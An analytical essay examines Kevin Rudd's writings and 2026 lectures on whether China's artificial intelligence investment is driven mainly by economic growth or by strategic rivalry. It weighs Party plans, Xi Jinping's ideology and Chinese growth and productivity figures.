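# Kevin Rudd and the debate over whether China's AI drive is mainly economic or mainly strategic

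## What would make a motive economic or strategic?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is among the highest priorities of the Chinese Communist Party (the Party, or CCP), which directs the Chinese state, the armed forces and, to varying degrees, the country's large firms. Observers disagree about why the Party wants AI. Some cite growth and productivity, while others cite military power, a wish to make other countries rely on Chinese technology, national standing, or the Party's hold on power at home. A foreign government has reason to trade and bargain over AI if it thinks China mainly wants to be richer, and to restrict what it sells if it thinks China mainly wants power over others.

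Kevin Rudd, prime minister of Australia from 2007 to 2010 and again in 2013, has one of the more developed positions in this debate. In an August 2026 lecture, covered in Country News' *Former PM warns of China leapfrogging the US with AI*, he presented AI as both China's remedy for weak growth and its means to "leapfrog the West". Rudd has a degree in Chinese language and history and served in Beijing as a young diplomat. He was ambassador in Washington for three years before returning to lead the Asia Society in 2026. The National Press Club's biography, *The Hon. Dr Kevin Rudd AC*, lists two books he wrote on China, *The Avoidable War* (2022) and *On Xi Jinping* (2024), the second of which grew out of his Oxford doctorate on Xi's ideology.

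Xi Jinping has been General Secretary of the Party, its highest office, since 2012. The Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior leaders, and the much larger Central Committee rank below him. China has made five-year plans since 1953. According to *Plenums and Plans in China* (Harris, 2026), the leadership first settles its priorities, the Central Committee turns them into detailed guidelines, and the plan follows the guidelines. The national legislature adopts the finished text, and ministries, provinces and cities then write their own plans, with considerable room to interpret what the central leadership wants.

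### How AI became a priority

- July 2017: The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the New Generation AI Development Plan. The goal for 2030, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), is to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center".
- October 2018: The Politburo holds its first study session on AI, a meeting at which an outside expert lectures and Xi gives a speech.
- April 2025: The Politburo holds its second. Xi calls for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software and for a strong push towards applications, in the state media report translated as CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University.)
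- August 2025: The State Council launches AI Plus, a programme for spreading AI through industry, services and government in stages up to 2035.
- March 2026: The legislature adopts the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in it, against six in the plan of 2021.

Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy who contributed to the same DigiChina forum, noted that officials drafted the earlier of those last two plans before generative AI took off and before the United States imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. He called the new plan "more security-driven". By contrast, Chinese planning officials said at a press conference in November 2026 that they would extend AI Plus through 2030 to foster new drivers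 of growth, as China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reported.

### The two motives

A motive is economic if China wants AI for growth, productivity, jobs or exports, regardless of the effect on the balance of power. It is strategic if China wants AI to gain power over other states or to deny them power over China. Under this definition, a government that builds its own chips so that no foreign supplier can cut it off has a strategic motive, even if it threatens nobody.

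If a new kind of AI raised output by a tenth in every country but left China's position against the United States unchanged, leaders with an economic motive would want it badly, while leaders with a purely strategic motive would be indifferent. Only a strategic motive would give leaders a reason to want a technology that made every country poorer, but China less so than its rivals. Real AI policy almost never separates the two motives this clearly, which is why the argument has gone on so long.

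Some aims fit neither definition. In the 2017 plan, the State Council expected AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help maintain social stability. That aim is about governing China's own citizens. National prestige is also hard to classify, since leaders may want it for its own sake.

Even once defined, the two motives are hard to separate in practice, partly because the same technology can serve both. Researchers in China adapted Llama, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download, for military intelligence work, according to an analysis collected in the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* (2025). If the armed forces can use a model from an American social media company, they can use one built for a Chinese factory or hospital. An observer therefore can't infer much about a system's eventual use from its civilian purpose. The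 State Council planned for such transfers, calling in its 2017 text for "two-way conversion" of military and civilian research results.

Economic growth also pays for military power. A leadership that wants a stronger army in 2040 has good reason to want a bigger economy in 2030, and may push hard for factory automation for that reason alone. Security also supports growth, because an economy is less likely to keep growing if a foreign government can cut off its supply of chips. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* lists the pairing of development and security among the plan's core principles. Rudd thinks Chinese leaders see the two as inseparable, according to remarks summarised in Global Neighbours' *Indo-Pacific to Shape America's Future, Kevin Rudd Says*. If he is right, outsiders who classify Chinese policies as either economic or strategic are making a distinction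 that the policymakers do not make. The distinction is still useful when a decision serves one aim at the expense of the other, because the leaders then have to choose between them.

Chinese officials often call AI "strategic", but the frequency of the word doesn't show whether their motive is economic or strategic. English readers naturally associate the word with rivalry and war, but officials often mean little more than "important for a long time to come". At the April 2025 session Xi called AI a "strategic technology", but the rest of his sentence, in CSET's translation, concerns industrial transformation and the way people produce and live. In the same speech he spoke of "strategic emerging industries", a label for sectors that the state wants to grow. Sometimes the word does mean more. In the 2017 plan the State Council used "strategic technology" in a paragraph about international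 competition and national security, then opened the next paragraph by calling AI "a new engine of economic development". The 2026 plan keeps economic development as the "central task" and also urges officials to secure "strategic initiative in fierce international competition" through high-quality development.

### Leaders, results and firms

People who seem to disagree about China's motives are often answering different questions. One may be describing what the leaders intend, another what their policies produce, and a third what Chinese companies want. Evidence about one of these can be poor evidence about the others.

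Data centres, the buildings full of chips that train and run AI, show that policy can produce results its makers did not intend. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that local governments had raced to build them to hit digitalisation targets, often with little regard for the power grid or for demand. The new five-year plan is meant to curb this construction. Nobody in the Politburo set out to waste scarce chips, so an idle data centre in a poor province is evidence of how officials win promotion, and only very indirectly of what Xi wants from AI. The United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Australia, pointed out that AI Plus set targets for AI "penetration" but gave no guidance on how to measure it. Local officials who have a target but no fixed measure have good reason to count generously, so official success figures also need careful reading. By December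 2026 planning officials were reporting penetration of more than 80 percent in key industries, according to *China Focus* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management argued in the DigiChina forum that the state rarely tells companies which model to build, and instead changes prices until "alignment with state objectives" becomes "the cheapest market option". The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products when the government compares bids. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, fitted its models to chips from the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon before the five-year plan was final, because public contracts had come to depend on it. Sun also sees a commercial reason for DeepSeek to give its models away, since a company short of chips can sensibly do so and compete on efficiency. If he is right, a profit-seeking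 firm can serve a strategic aim without sharing it, so DeepSeek's releases alone are not enough to establish the Party's motive. The state could also have strategic reasons for supporting a founder whose own outlook is clearly commercial.

### Four kinds of evidence

Public statements are the most plentiful evidence of what the leaders themselves want. Rudd takes them seriously, and his interviewer on ABC (2026), the Australian broadcaster, summed up his view of Xi as "he means what he says". That is a reasonable starting point, since a leader who runs a vast bureaucracy has to tell it what he wants, but Xi also speaks to other audiences. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China must make breakthroughs to "win superiority in the field of AI". In July 2026, before foreign guests in Shanghai, he praised openness and "win-win cooperation" and urged countries not to overstretch the idea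 of national security, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because according to the 2025 report he also called AI an international public good. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, even took Xi's presence in Shanghai as a sign that AI was becoming a pillar of geopolitical strategy.

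Specialists also read the same words differently. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 session, which discussed a report only a few pages long, the independent researcher Kristy Loke saw a policy led by economic value and the spread of AI through industry. Triolo saw a response to an existential threat and wrote "game on for AI supremacy". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw both growth and self-sufficiency in it, and was most struck by how strongly Xi had spoken about risk. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* recorded that provincial leaders swiftly declared their agreement with Xi's directives, but officials who repeat their superior's words add little independent evidence of motive.

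Internal Party texts are hard to obtain, though they should be better evidence of motive than statements meant to win over foreign audiences, since officials need real instructions. Outsiders know about the April 2025 session mainly from the state media report, which covers the expert's lecture and the leaders' discussion in two sentences. The expert "put forth suggestions for work", but the report does not include the suggestions or any sign of who disagreed. When a fuller text does come out, it is usually because someone chose to release it. Internal documents can also obscure motives. A ministry that wants money will describe its project in whatever terms the leadership currently favours, so it may justify a chip programme by jobs one year and by national security the next.

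The amount China spends on AI does not show why it is spending the money, though spending is harder to fake than enthusiasm. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) of 26 August reported an official figure of 2,185 exaflops for China's AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026 (one exaflop is a quintillion calculations a second). That total would be the same whether the leaders wanted the capacity for hospitals or missiles. Comparing civilian and military budgets does not settle the question either. Putting AI into every factory and clinic in a country of 1.4 billion people costs far more than putting it into a command post, so civilian spending could far exceed military spending even if the leaders cared more about the military. Much of the money also comes from companies, banks and provinces with purposes of their own.

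The best evidence of a motive is what leaders choose when their aims conflict, because they have to give something up. The United States Studies Centre reported that in 2025 the Chinese government, citing security concerns, told its largest AI firms, including ByteDance and Alibaba, not to buy chips from the American company Nvidia. The order appears to put security ahead of growth. But such choices are rare, and interpreting them requires outsiders to guess what the leaders thought they were giving up. If they expected Washington to cut off the chips eventually, they may have seen the order as a way to protect growth. Even a clear choice of security over growth shows only that the leaders would give up that much growth, and they might refuse to give up more.

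### One data centre, several explanations

A single policy can be read as either economic or strategic. In late 2025 the provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia began to cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that ran on Chinese chips. Centres using Nvidia chips got no discount, the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported. Technology companies had complained to regulators about running costs, because most Chinese chips use more power for the same work.

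This subsidy fits the view that China wants growth, because the provinces are poor and have energy to spare, and a national scheme already moves computing work there from the crowded east coast. Cheaper computing also helps small firms adopt AI. The subsidy also fits the view that China wants military strength, because the armed forces may one day need those machines, and machines with Chinese chips would keep their supply of parts through a war or an embargo. The defence publisher Janes notes that the same five-year plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI shapes weapons and command. Those who suspect a plan to make other countries dependent on China can point out that the subsidy guarantees Huawei a home market from which to sell abroad. Those who think the Party cares most about its own rule can cite the use of AI in public security, which is part of AI Plus. Those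 who think it cares most about prestige can argue that every such centre shows China can manage without Nvidia. Those who think Beijing is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, can point to the plan's studies of ultra-large computing clusters. The subsidy also serves companies that want lower bills and provinces that want investment.

Even the reports of the subsidy disagree about what caused the higher costs. Il Sole 24 Ore attributed them to Beijing's own ban on Nvidia chips, while *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development*, a report in Hong Kong's The Standard, attributed them to American export restrictions. The provinces are paying for a security decision that China's leaders made freely if the first account is right, and offsetting economic damage that another government caused if the second is.

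The details of the policy narrow the possible motives a little. A government that wanted only the most computing for its money would subsidise any efficient chip, so the rule against foreign chips counts against the simplest growth motive. The rule is still consistent with an economic motive if the state is sheltering a young industry until it can compete. In that case, the state should stop paying once Chinese chips are competitive or it is clear that they never will be, whereas a planner who fears an embargo would keep paying even if they never became competitive. A military motive would need different evidence, such as contracts that give the armed forces priority use of the computers. Evidence that China wants other countries to depend on it would have to include foreign customers who could not easily switch suppliers.

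## What does Kevin Rudd argue?

Rudd's case about AI grew out of a longer study of Xi's ideology. According to Asia Society's *Hon. Kevin Rudd*, in 2018 he was already describing technology as a field of rivalry separate from security and economics, and saying that the United States and China had formed an "AI duopoly". Around that time he began the research for his Oxford doctorate. He told the Octavian Report, in *The Mind of Xi Jinping*, that he had expected to map Xi's nationalism but was less prepared for how much time Xi spends on Marx and Lenin, which he said was more than any Chinese leader had spent since Mao Zedong.

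### Marxist nationalism

In *The World According to Xi Jinping*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Rudd (2022) called Xi's ideology "Marxist nationalism". He described three moves away from the course set by Deng Xiaoping, who opened China's economy after 1978. Xi has moved politics to the "Leninist left", giving a disciplined Party a hand in every part of public life. He has moved economics to the "Marxist left", with more state ownership and industrial policy and some redistribution of income. He has moved foreign policy to the "nationalist right", pressing China's claims abroad where Deng had advised patience.

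Rudd also tried to explain why officials would take the theory seriously. Historical materialism is the Marxist doctrine that class struggle moves societies through successive stages. Xi uses it to argue that China is advancing to a higher stage of socialism while capitalist countries decline. Dialectical materialism holds that change comes from the collision of opposing forces, and Xi uses it to cast an arrogant private sector at home and the United States abroad as opponents in a necessary struggle. Party analysts track this struggle by estimating China's "comprehensive national power", which combines military, economic and technological strength with diplomatic influence, and comparing it with that of the United States and its allies. By this measure, any gain in technology is also a gain in power.

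The economic turn was the slowest of the three. In 2013 the Central Committee adopted a reform document that gave the market "the decisive role" in allocating resources. By Rudd's account those reforms stalled in 2015, the year a stock market bubble burst. Between 2015 and 2021 state-owned firms received trillions of dollars from "industry guidance funds", which invest public money in sectors the state favours. In 2017 Xi changed the Party's central task from growing the economy, as it had been under Deng, to correcting "unbalanced and inadequate development". Planners later added "dual circulation", which Rudd took to mean that China would rely less on the world while the world came to rely more on China.

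In the essay, Rudd described the problem that he would later say the Party wants AI to solve, though he did not discuss AI itself. He called the economy Xi's "Achilles' heel". He argued that Party control would frighten private investors, and that China already had an ageing population, a shrinking workforce, heavy debts and low productivity growth. If growth fell far enough, the leaders would have to choose between spending on pensions and health care and spending on national security, industrial policy and infrastructure abroad. In that passage, growth pays for both welfare and national power, and Rudd did not say that the leaders want it mainly for either.

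### The ten circles

In a February 2024 lecture at Florida International University, Rudd described Xi's priorities as ten concentric circles, with the most important at the centre. According to FIU's *Australia's ambassador to U.S. discusses China's foreign policy shifts and their meaning*, the innermost circle is keeping the Party and Xi in power. National unity, including control of Taiwan, comes next, and then the world's strongest economy, built with the help of technology. Farther out are compliant neighbours, a United States pushed back from its forward positions in Asia, influence on other continents and a changed global order. Rudd added that China wants the world's markets to depend on it.

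Technology therefore belongs with the economy, in a circle much closer to the center than those that concern foreign policy. This placement doesn't establish that Rudd thinks the technology drive is economic. Being "the strongest in the world" means being ahead of other countries, which a government that wanted only higher living standards would not need. The order of the circles also doesn't show which goals serve which. A leader could rank growth third and still pursue it mostly because the first two goals depend on it.

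The university's summary is loose. According to it, Xi wanted a more Western and market-based economy from 2014, which is nearly the opposite of what Rudd had published two years before the lecture. Rudd's interview with the Octavian Report a year later is a better guide. There he used the circles only for foreign policy, starting with China's fourteen neighbours and ending with the rules of international institutions. He said Xi wants those neighbours to become more economically dependent on China, and wants China to be the "indispensable economic power" for Europe, Africa, Latin America and the rest of Asia.

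### AI as an open question

Rudd summarised *On Xi Jinping* in the autumn of 2024 in the *C.V. Starr & Co. Annual Lecture on China* at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He said ideology sets a "band of meaning" within which the leadership authorises the rest of the Party to think and act. He argued that when the leader shifts the band, policy changes, and China's behaviour changes as a result.

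Rudd gave two reasons for Xi's move to the left in economics. The first concerned the Party's hold on power, as Xi feared that the owners of the largest private companies, such as Jack Ma of Alibaba, would become a dominant force in Chinese politics. The second was strategic, as Xi saw the United States as a growing adversary and wanted an economy that could survive "comprehensive economic sanctions" in a crisis over Taiwan. Neither reason was a wish for faster growth, and Rudd thinks the move has slowed China's growth because it discouraged the private firms that produce about 61 percent of national output.

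An audience member asked whether American restrictions on technology had served China's goal of self-reliance. Rudd replied that China launched Made in China 2025, a plan to lead the world in ten fields of technology, in 2015, when the Obama administration was still trying to work with Beijing. The State Council's AI plan followed in 2017, years before the Biden administration's limits on chips. These dates show that Xi's ambition came before the chip limits, but not how much the limits strengthened it. Rudd said he was in no position to judge the effect of the American measures.

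Rudd was tentative about AI and growth. He said productivity growth was failing, unless state investment in AI "crosses that productivity divide in a way we can't yet anticipate". He doubted that officials would spend the money well, but Chinese contacts had told him privately that if China wasted 90 percent of it and used 10 percent productively, it would still be ahead of the United States. The remark doesn't prove a strategic motive, since venture capitalists also expect most of their bets to fail, but the people who made it were judging success by China's lead over the United States rather than by the return on the money. Rudd also asked what an AI productivity boom would do to employment and social stability in a country with an income per head of about $13,000.

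### The 2026 lecture, step by step

Since leaving the embassy, Rudd has often spoken about AI, and descriptions of his talks link it to both strategy and economics. His website's *Media* page lists a lecture in Adelaide on the significance of AI in the strategic competition between the United States and China, and a talk at Princeton about Xi's economic model and the consequences of AI "turbocharging" it. Other appearances had less to do with AI. His website's *'Never Underestimate Xi Jinping'* describes his interview with the American podcaster Ezra Klein as covering Xi's ideology and ambitions, and the Australian Financial Review's *Rudd fears China may move to seize Taiwan in 2028* highlighted his warning about an attack on the island.

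Rudd explained the economic basis for his argument in a May 2026 conversation with the political scientist Ian Bremmer, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). He said China's private consumption and property sector were flat and private investment was growing only a little, which left technology and net exports as the two strong parts of the economy. He put real growth at 2 or 3 percent, well below the official figure, based on outside analysts such as the research firm Rhodium.

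His August lecture, at the Australian National University, was about how Xi's economic strategy has changed. Taken together with what he said in May, the account in Country News gives an argument in five steps:

1. Chinese households and private firms spend too little to drive growth at home.
2. Growth therefore rests on selling the excess abroad, and over twelve months China ran a trade surplus of about US$1.2 trillion.
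3. Cheap Chinese goods have disrupted industries elsewhere and the United States has responded with tariffs, which threaten that growth.
4. The Party sees productivity from AI as an overwhelmingly positive answer.
5. The same productivity would carry China past the West, where the earlier hope was to catch up.

The step from the surplus to the threat is stronger than it looks. A country's output is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so a trade surplus adds to growth only in a year when it gets bigger. In an economy that produces $20 trillion a year, a rise in the surplus from $1 trillion to $1.2 trillion adds one percentage point to growth. If the surplus stays at $1.2 trillion the next year, it adds nothing. A government that counts on net exports for growth therefore has to keep enlarging the surplus, which usually means taking more business from foreign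 producers and provoking more tariffs. Rudd drew a similar conclusion in September, when he told Singapore's foreign minister that growth from state-driven investment and net exports "becomes unsustainable", according to Garekar (2026), in *What the West misses when it judges China's dogged AI pursuit*.

It is harder to see how AI solves the problem. If Chinese factories already make more than Chinese households buy, using AI to make still more will add to the excess unless household incomes rise with output. Otherwise the extra goods will go abroad and face the same tariffs. AI would help more with the other weaknesses Rudd listed in 2022, because a country with fewer workers needs each of them to produce more. His argument therefore works better as an account of the Party's hopes than as a forecast. Country News reports it that way, and Rudd's own doubts in 2024 about wasted capital and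 lost jobs are reasons to read it that way.

A finance ministry worried about finding a new source of growth before the old one fails could accept the first four steps and have no interest in the fifth. To "leapfrog the West", China has to get ahead of particular countries, and it could escape its dependence on exports without doing that. Rudd evidently thinks Xi wants both the new growth and the lead over the West.

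### The visible hand

In the same lecture, Rudd said that Chinese Marxist literature now speaks explicitly of "the visible hand of the state". The phrase reverses Adam Smith's "invisible hand", the idea that people who buy and sell for their own reasons coordinate without anyone directing them. Country News took Rudd to be suggesting that AI could let the state allocate resources itself and do away with the free-market model altogether.

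The idea answers an old objection to central planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that knowledge of what people want and what things cost to make is scattered among millions of people, and that prices bring it together in a way no planning office can. Someone who believes in AI planning can reply that a state with real-time data on payments, stock levels and factory output, and machines able to process all of it, might work out what to produce without waiting for prices to move.

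That reply deals with only part of the objection. Much of the information Hayek had in mind does not exist as data until somebody has to choose and pay. People also change what they report once they know a planner will act on it. A factory manager, for example, may ask for more steel than the factory needs. Better computing does not remove that incentive, though it may help catch some of the cheating.

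Chinese doctrine supports the claim less than the phrase "visible hand" suggests. The phrase is an old one in Party language, usually paired with the "invisible hand" of the market. In May 2014, a few months after the Central Committee had called the market's role decisive, Xi told a Politburo study session that China should make good use of both hands, the market's and the government's. A Chinese writer who praises the visible hand today may therefore be saying nothing new. The first half of Rudd's sentence, "no more invisible hand of the market", would be new, but the newspaper names no Chinese author who goes that far.

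The university's announcement of the lecture, the Australian Centre on China in the World's *The Evolution of Chinese Economic Strategy Under Xi Jinping* (2026), gives a milder version of the argument. It says that Xi began by proclaiming the decisive role of markets and now advocates "top-level design", "national self-sufficiency" and "comprehensive security", with technology and industrial policy driving the economy. A state can do all of that and still keep its markets. Charles Sun's description of Chinese AI policy in the DigiChina forum fits this version well, since he found that the state steers companies mostly by changing the prices they face.

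Another of Rudd's remarks that evening also weakens the case for the stronger reading. He said the Party's difficulty is that it must work with the private sector, which has the technology and the innovation, without jeopardising its ideology. A Party close to replacing the market with a machine would not have that difficulty. Rudd had also told his American audience in 2024 that he questioned whether state funds and part-state ownership could use capital as well as private firms do. He seems to be reporting an ambition he finds in Chinese texts, and it is quite possibly real. If it is, it gives the Party another reason to want AI, one that has little to do with growth or foreign rivals, because officials who allocate resources also decide who prospers.

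### Does he rank the motives?

Rudd ranks Xi's goals, putting the Party's power first, national unity second and the economy third. He has not said in any of these statements whether the AI drive is mainly economic or mainly strategic, and the two accounts of his August lecture emphasize different sides. The Australian Centre on China in the World, advertising the lecture, wrote that Xi wants China to leapfrog the United States in AI, quantum computing and fusion, and hopes these will be "crucial tools" in the strategic competition between them. Country News, reporting what was newsworthy for general readers, gave most of its space to growth, tariffs and trade. Neither account is a transcript, and both could be accurate.

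The evidence is better on whether Rudd treats growth as a means to power. He told the Octavian Report that Deng and his successors set aside the struggle with the United States to build "national wealth and power", after which China would reappraise. On this account, Xi made that reappraisal. In an August 2026 interview with ABC, Rudd said the central strategic question of the century is which power will stand at the centre of the world's political and economic order. He joined the two kinds of order in one phrase, much as Party analysts combine economic and military strength in one index.

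Elsewhere, Rudd treats growth as a way to keep the Party secure at home, and diplomacy as a way to support growth. He wrote in 2022 that slow growth endangers the Party's "social contract" with the people, who have long accepted its rule while their lives improved. In May 2026 he explained Xi's wish for calmer relations with Washington almost entirely by economic need: access to the American market, fewer new tariffs and fewer new limits on chips. At the World Policy Conference, he had attributed an earlier summit to similar worries about falling trade and foreign investment.

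In Rudd's account, economic growth supports the Party's rule at home and builds the power that China can use abroad. He has not said which matters more when Xi approves money for AI. The Xi whom Rudd describes would welcome an AI that enriched every country equally, because unemployment is a danger to the Party, but he would not think it had brought China closer to winning its contest with the United States.

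### Can ideology explain an AI policy?

Rudd's method depends on taking Party texts seriously, and he knows that many people in the West do not. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that, in their view, Deng got rid of ideology and what remains is "just an artifice for something else". This objection is strong when applied to AI. A government with slow growth, an ageing population and a hostile supplier of chips would want its own AI industry whether or not its leaders had read Marx. Rudd himself compared the scale of China's guidance funds to the Inflation Reduction Act and the CHIPS and Science Act, through which the United States subsidised clean energy and chip factories. Since the United States adopted industrial policy without Marxism, China's industrial policy is weak evidence that its leaders are guided by Marxism.

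Rudd replies that Xi is a "true believer", and he offers two kinds of evidence. First, Xi tells the Party what he intends before policy changes. In a 2013 speech to propaganda officials, which leaked months later, he warned that regimes begin to collapse when their ideology decays, and years of purges and tighter controls followed. Second, Xi has kept to his course even when it hurt the economy. In The Diplomat's interview *Kevin Rudd on Xi Jinping*, Rudd said the economic cost of Xi's ideological experiment became fully apparent in 2023, yet in his judgement the 2024 Party meeting on the economy brought no change of ideology. A leader who cared only about growth would probably have done more to win back private investors. But Xi might have accepted the economic damage for reasons of security or personal power, which don't require belief in a theory of history.

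Party texts have a mixed record as forecasts. An analyst who relied on the Central Committee's reform document in 2013 would have predicted a decade of market reform and been badly wrong. Rudd acknowledges this, calling the path of economic policy "uneven, contested, and at times contradictory". It is easier to identify the speech that mattered in hindsight. Events also seem to have shaped the ideology. Rudd explains Xi's move left in economics by pointing to the market crash of 2015 and the trade war with the first Trump administration. He allows for some of this when he writes that ideology drives policy "more often than the other way around", and he told The Diplomat that ideology is "not the only predictor" of change.

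A harder problem comes from Rudd's distinction between strategic change, which follows from ideology, and tactical change, which Xi can make at any time. In February 2025 Xi called China's leading entrepreneurs to a meeting and seated Jack Ma, long out of favour, in the front row. Rudd told the Octavian Report that this was the first indication he had seen of Xi reconsidering the ideological fundamentals, but on balance he judged it tactical. If every concession to private business counts as tactical, no concession could count against his theory. Rudd does suggest something that would count and that outsiders could observe, a formal revision of the line Xi announced in 2017. He noted that Xi had not made one.

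The ideological and pragmatic readings of Xi predict similar spending on AI chips and data centres, but they differ more over who he would want in charge. A pragmatic leader who needed growth would let successful private developers lead as long as they delivered results. Xi as Rudd's books describe him would want the Party inside those companies even if that slowed them down.

### Managed strategic competition

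Rudd has recommended "managed strategic competition" between the United States and China since before the current AI boom. The Harvard Crimson (2019) reported him offering it as a "third way" between those who want American dominance and those who want Chinese supremacy. He said war between the two countries was possible, but neither inevitable nor probable. The idea is central to *The Avoidable War*. When the book came out, he said the two governments needed minimal rules "simply to avoid blowing each other's brains out by accident", in Axios' *Former Australian PM Kevin Rudd on U.S.-China "managed competition"* (2022). Rudd (2024), in *Address to Glasgow University*, still saw a "continued need" for the policy.

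He set out its four parts to the Council on Foreign Relations. The United States and its allies would keep enough military strength to convince Xi that an attack on Taiwan would be too risky and too damaging for China. The American and Chinese militaries would keep talking, so that a collision at sea or in the air does not grow into an unplanned war. Both countries would compete as hard as they like in trade, investment, technology and ideas, and "may the best team win". They would also leave room to work together on shared dangers such as pandemics, climate change and financial crises.

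In Rudd's scheme, AI falls mainly under open competition. He treats the contest as lasting and does not ask either side to give up trying to lead. But AI's military uses also affect deterrence, and in 2026 he raised the possibility of talks between Washington and Beijing on the most dangerous models. The scheme was easier to design for things that fit in one field, such as warships or trade, than for a technology that belongs in nearly all of them.

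Most of Rudd's policy would make sense whatever China wants from AI. A leadership that mainly wants growth will benefit from stable markets, and one that mainly wants power will carefully weigh the forces opposing it. So nobody can tell from the policy which motive Rudd thinks is stronger.

His own findings suggest that such an arrangement might not last. He told the same audience that internal Chinese texts describe the calmer relations with Washington since November 2023 as a tactical change, useful while the economy recovers. According to The Singju Post's transcript of his May 2026 conversation with Bremmer, he said Chinese leaders believe they are winning the competition, a judgement he considers premature. Leaders who expect to be stronger in ten years have good reason to avoid a war now, but less reason to accept limits that would still bind them once they are ahead.

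The question of motive matters most for export controls. Denying China chips is hard to reconcile with competition in which the best team wins, but deterrence may require it if the chips would go into weapons. Rudd has said that Xi wants to head off further chip controls, but his four-part policy does not settle whether Washington should agree to forgo them.

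## How far does the need for economic growth explain the investment?

Rudd's argument starts from the premise that China's economy is running out of ways to grow, and figures from the autumn of 2026 mostly support him. Output rose by 4.3 percent in the second quarter and 4.5 percent in the third, against a target of 4.5 to 5 percent for the year, according to Xinhua's *High-frequency data show improving trend in Chinese economy in October* (2026). Those rates are high by European standards, but much of China's growth over several decades came from an expanding workforce and a building boom, both of which have ended.

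### The slowdown

China had about 725 million people employed at the end of 2025. According to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026), output rose by 5.0 percent that year and output per worker by 6.1 percent, which implies that employment fell by about 1 percent. There were 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths. People aged 60 and over make up 23 percent of the population, and Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* gives a forecast of 32.5 percent by 2035. Asia Times noted that ageing also raises the cost of health and elder care while pension contributions grow more slowly.

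The property slump has done more damage in the short run. Housing investment fell from 12.3 percent of GDP in 2020 to 6.1 percent in 2025, according to *People's Republic of China* (2026), the International Monetary Fund's regular review of the economy. Goldman Sachs estimated that property took about two percentage points off growth in both 2024 and 2025. The slump deepened in the first ten months of 2026, when investment in property development fell 21.6 percent from a year earlier and total fixed investment fell 8.1 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's fixed-asset investment down 8.1 pct in first 10 months* (2026). Excluding property, fixed investment fell 5.1 percent. AI is one of the few exceptions. Xinhua reports that capital investment in frontier fields such as AI and humanoid robots roughly quadrupled in the year to October. But investment in high-tech industries as a whole rose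 only 4 percent, far too little to replace the lost construction.

Household spending has not made up the difference. Retail sales of consumer goods rose by 1 percent in the first ten months of 2026 and by 0.4 percent in October, according to Xinhua's *China's retail sales of goods, services up 2.5 pct in first 10 months* (2026), although spending on services grew faster. The government also cannot easily solve the problem by borrowing, because total debt outside the financial sector rose from 272 percent of GDP in 2020 to 313 percent in 2025, and the IMF expects it to reach 347 percent by 2030.

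Productivity growth could in principle compensate for all of this, but it has slowed too. The usual measure is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. If a factory makes more with the same workers and machines, its total factor productivity has risen. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Jeffrey Ding cites an estimate that China's total factor productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year in the decade before the global financial crisis and by 0.7 percent a year from 2009 to 2018. In another data set he cites, it fell slightly during most of the second period.

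China's leaders still want a good deal of growth. The Central Committee gave no growth figure in its proposals for the current five-year plan, but the South China Morning Post reported that Party authorities published a figure of 4.17 percent a year until 2035 in an explanatory book. According to Reuters, they based it on a goal of more than $20,000 of GDP per head in 2035 and assumed that the population would shrink by about 0.2 percent a year. GDP per head was about $14,000 in 2025. China Daily (2025) explained that the same goal means doubling the 2020 level of GDP per head at constant prices.

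By IMF figures, China's economy grew by about 30 percent between 2020 and 2025. Ten more years at 4.17 percent would add another 50 percent, just about enough to double the 2020 economy by 2035. But the IMF expects growth to fall from 4.5 percent in 2026 to 3.4 percent in 2030. If that forecast is right, growth would have to average about 4.4 percent a year from 2031 to 2035. Few economies as large, with populations as old, have managed such a recovery.

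### What the target asks of each worker

An economy's output is the number of workers multiplied by output per worker. If the workforce shrinks by 1 percent a year, as it did in 2025, and output must still grow by 4.17 percent a year, output per worker has to rise by 5.22 percent a year (1.0417 ÷ 0.99 − 1). That is 1.05 percentage points more than a stable workforce would require.

Published estimates of how much AI could add to growth differ widely. Goldman Sachs economists expected generative AI to add 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points by 2030. *AI-driven new economy of scale* (2024), a study by the Chinese investment bank CICC, puts the gain at 0.8 points a year until 2035, which would leave the economy 9.8 percent larger than it would otherwise be. The table applies the midpoint of the Goldman Sachs range and the full CICC estimate to different rates of workforce decline.

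| Workforce shrinks each year by | Output per worker must rise by | Extra rise due to the shrinkage | Share AI covers, low estimate (0.25 points) | Share AI covers, high estimate (0.8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.17% | none | – | – |
| 0.5% | 4.69% | 0.52 points | about half | all |
| 1% | 5.22% | 1.05 points | about a quarter | about three quarters |
| 1.5% | 5.76% | 1.59 points | about a sixth | about half |

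The required 5.22 percent growth in output per worker is less than the 6.1 percent that China officially achieved in 2025, so the shrinking workforce doesn't by itself make the target unachievable. If real economic growth was only 2 or 3 percent, as Rudd thinks, output per worker rose by 3 or 4 percent and the target looks much harder to meet. The more serious difficulty is that Chinese workers have become more productive largely because each has had more capital to work with, and investment is now falling.

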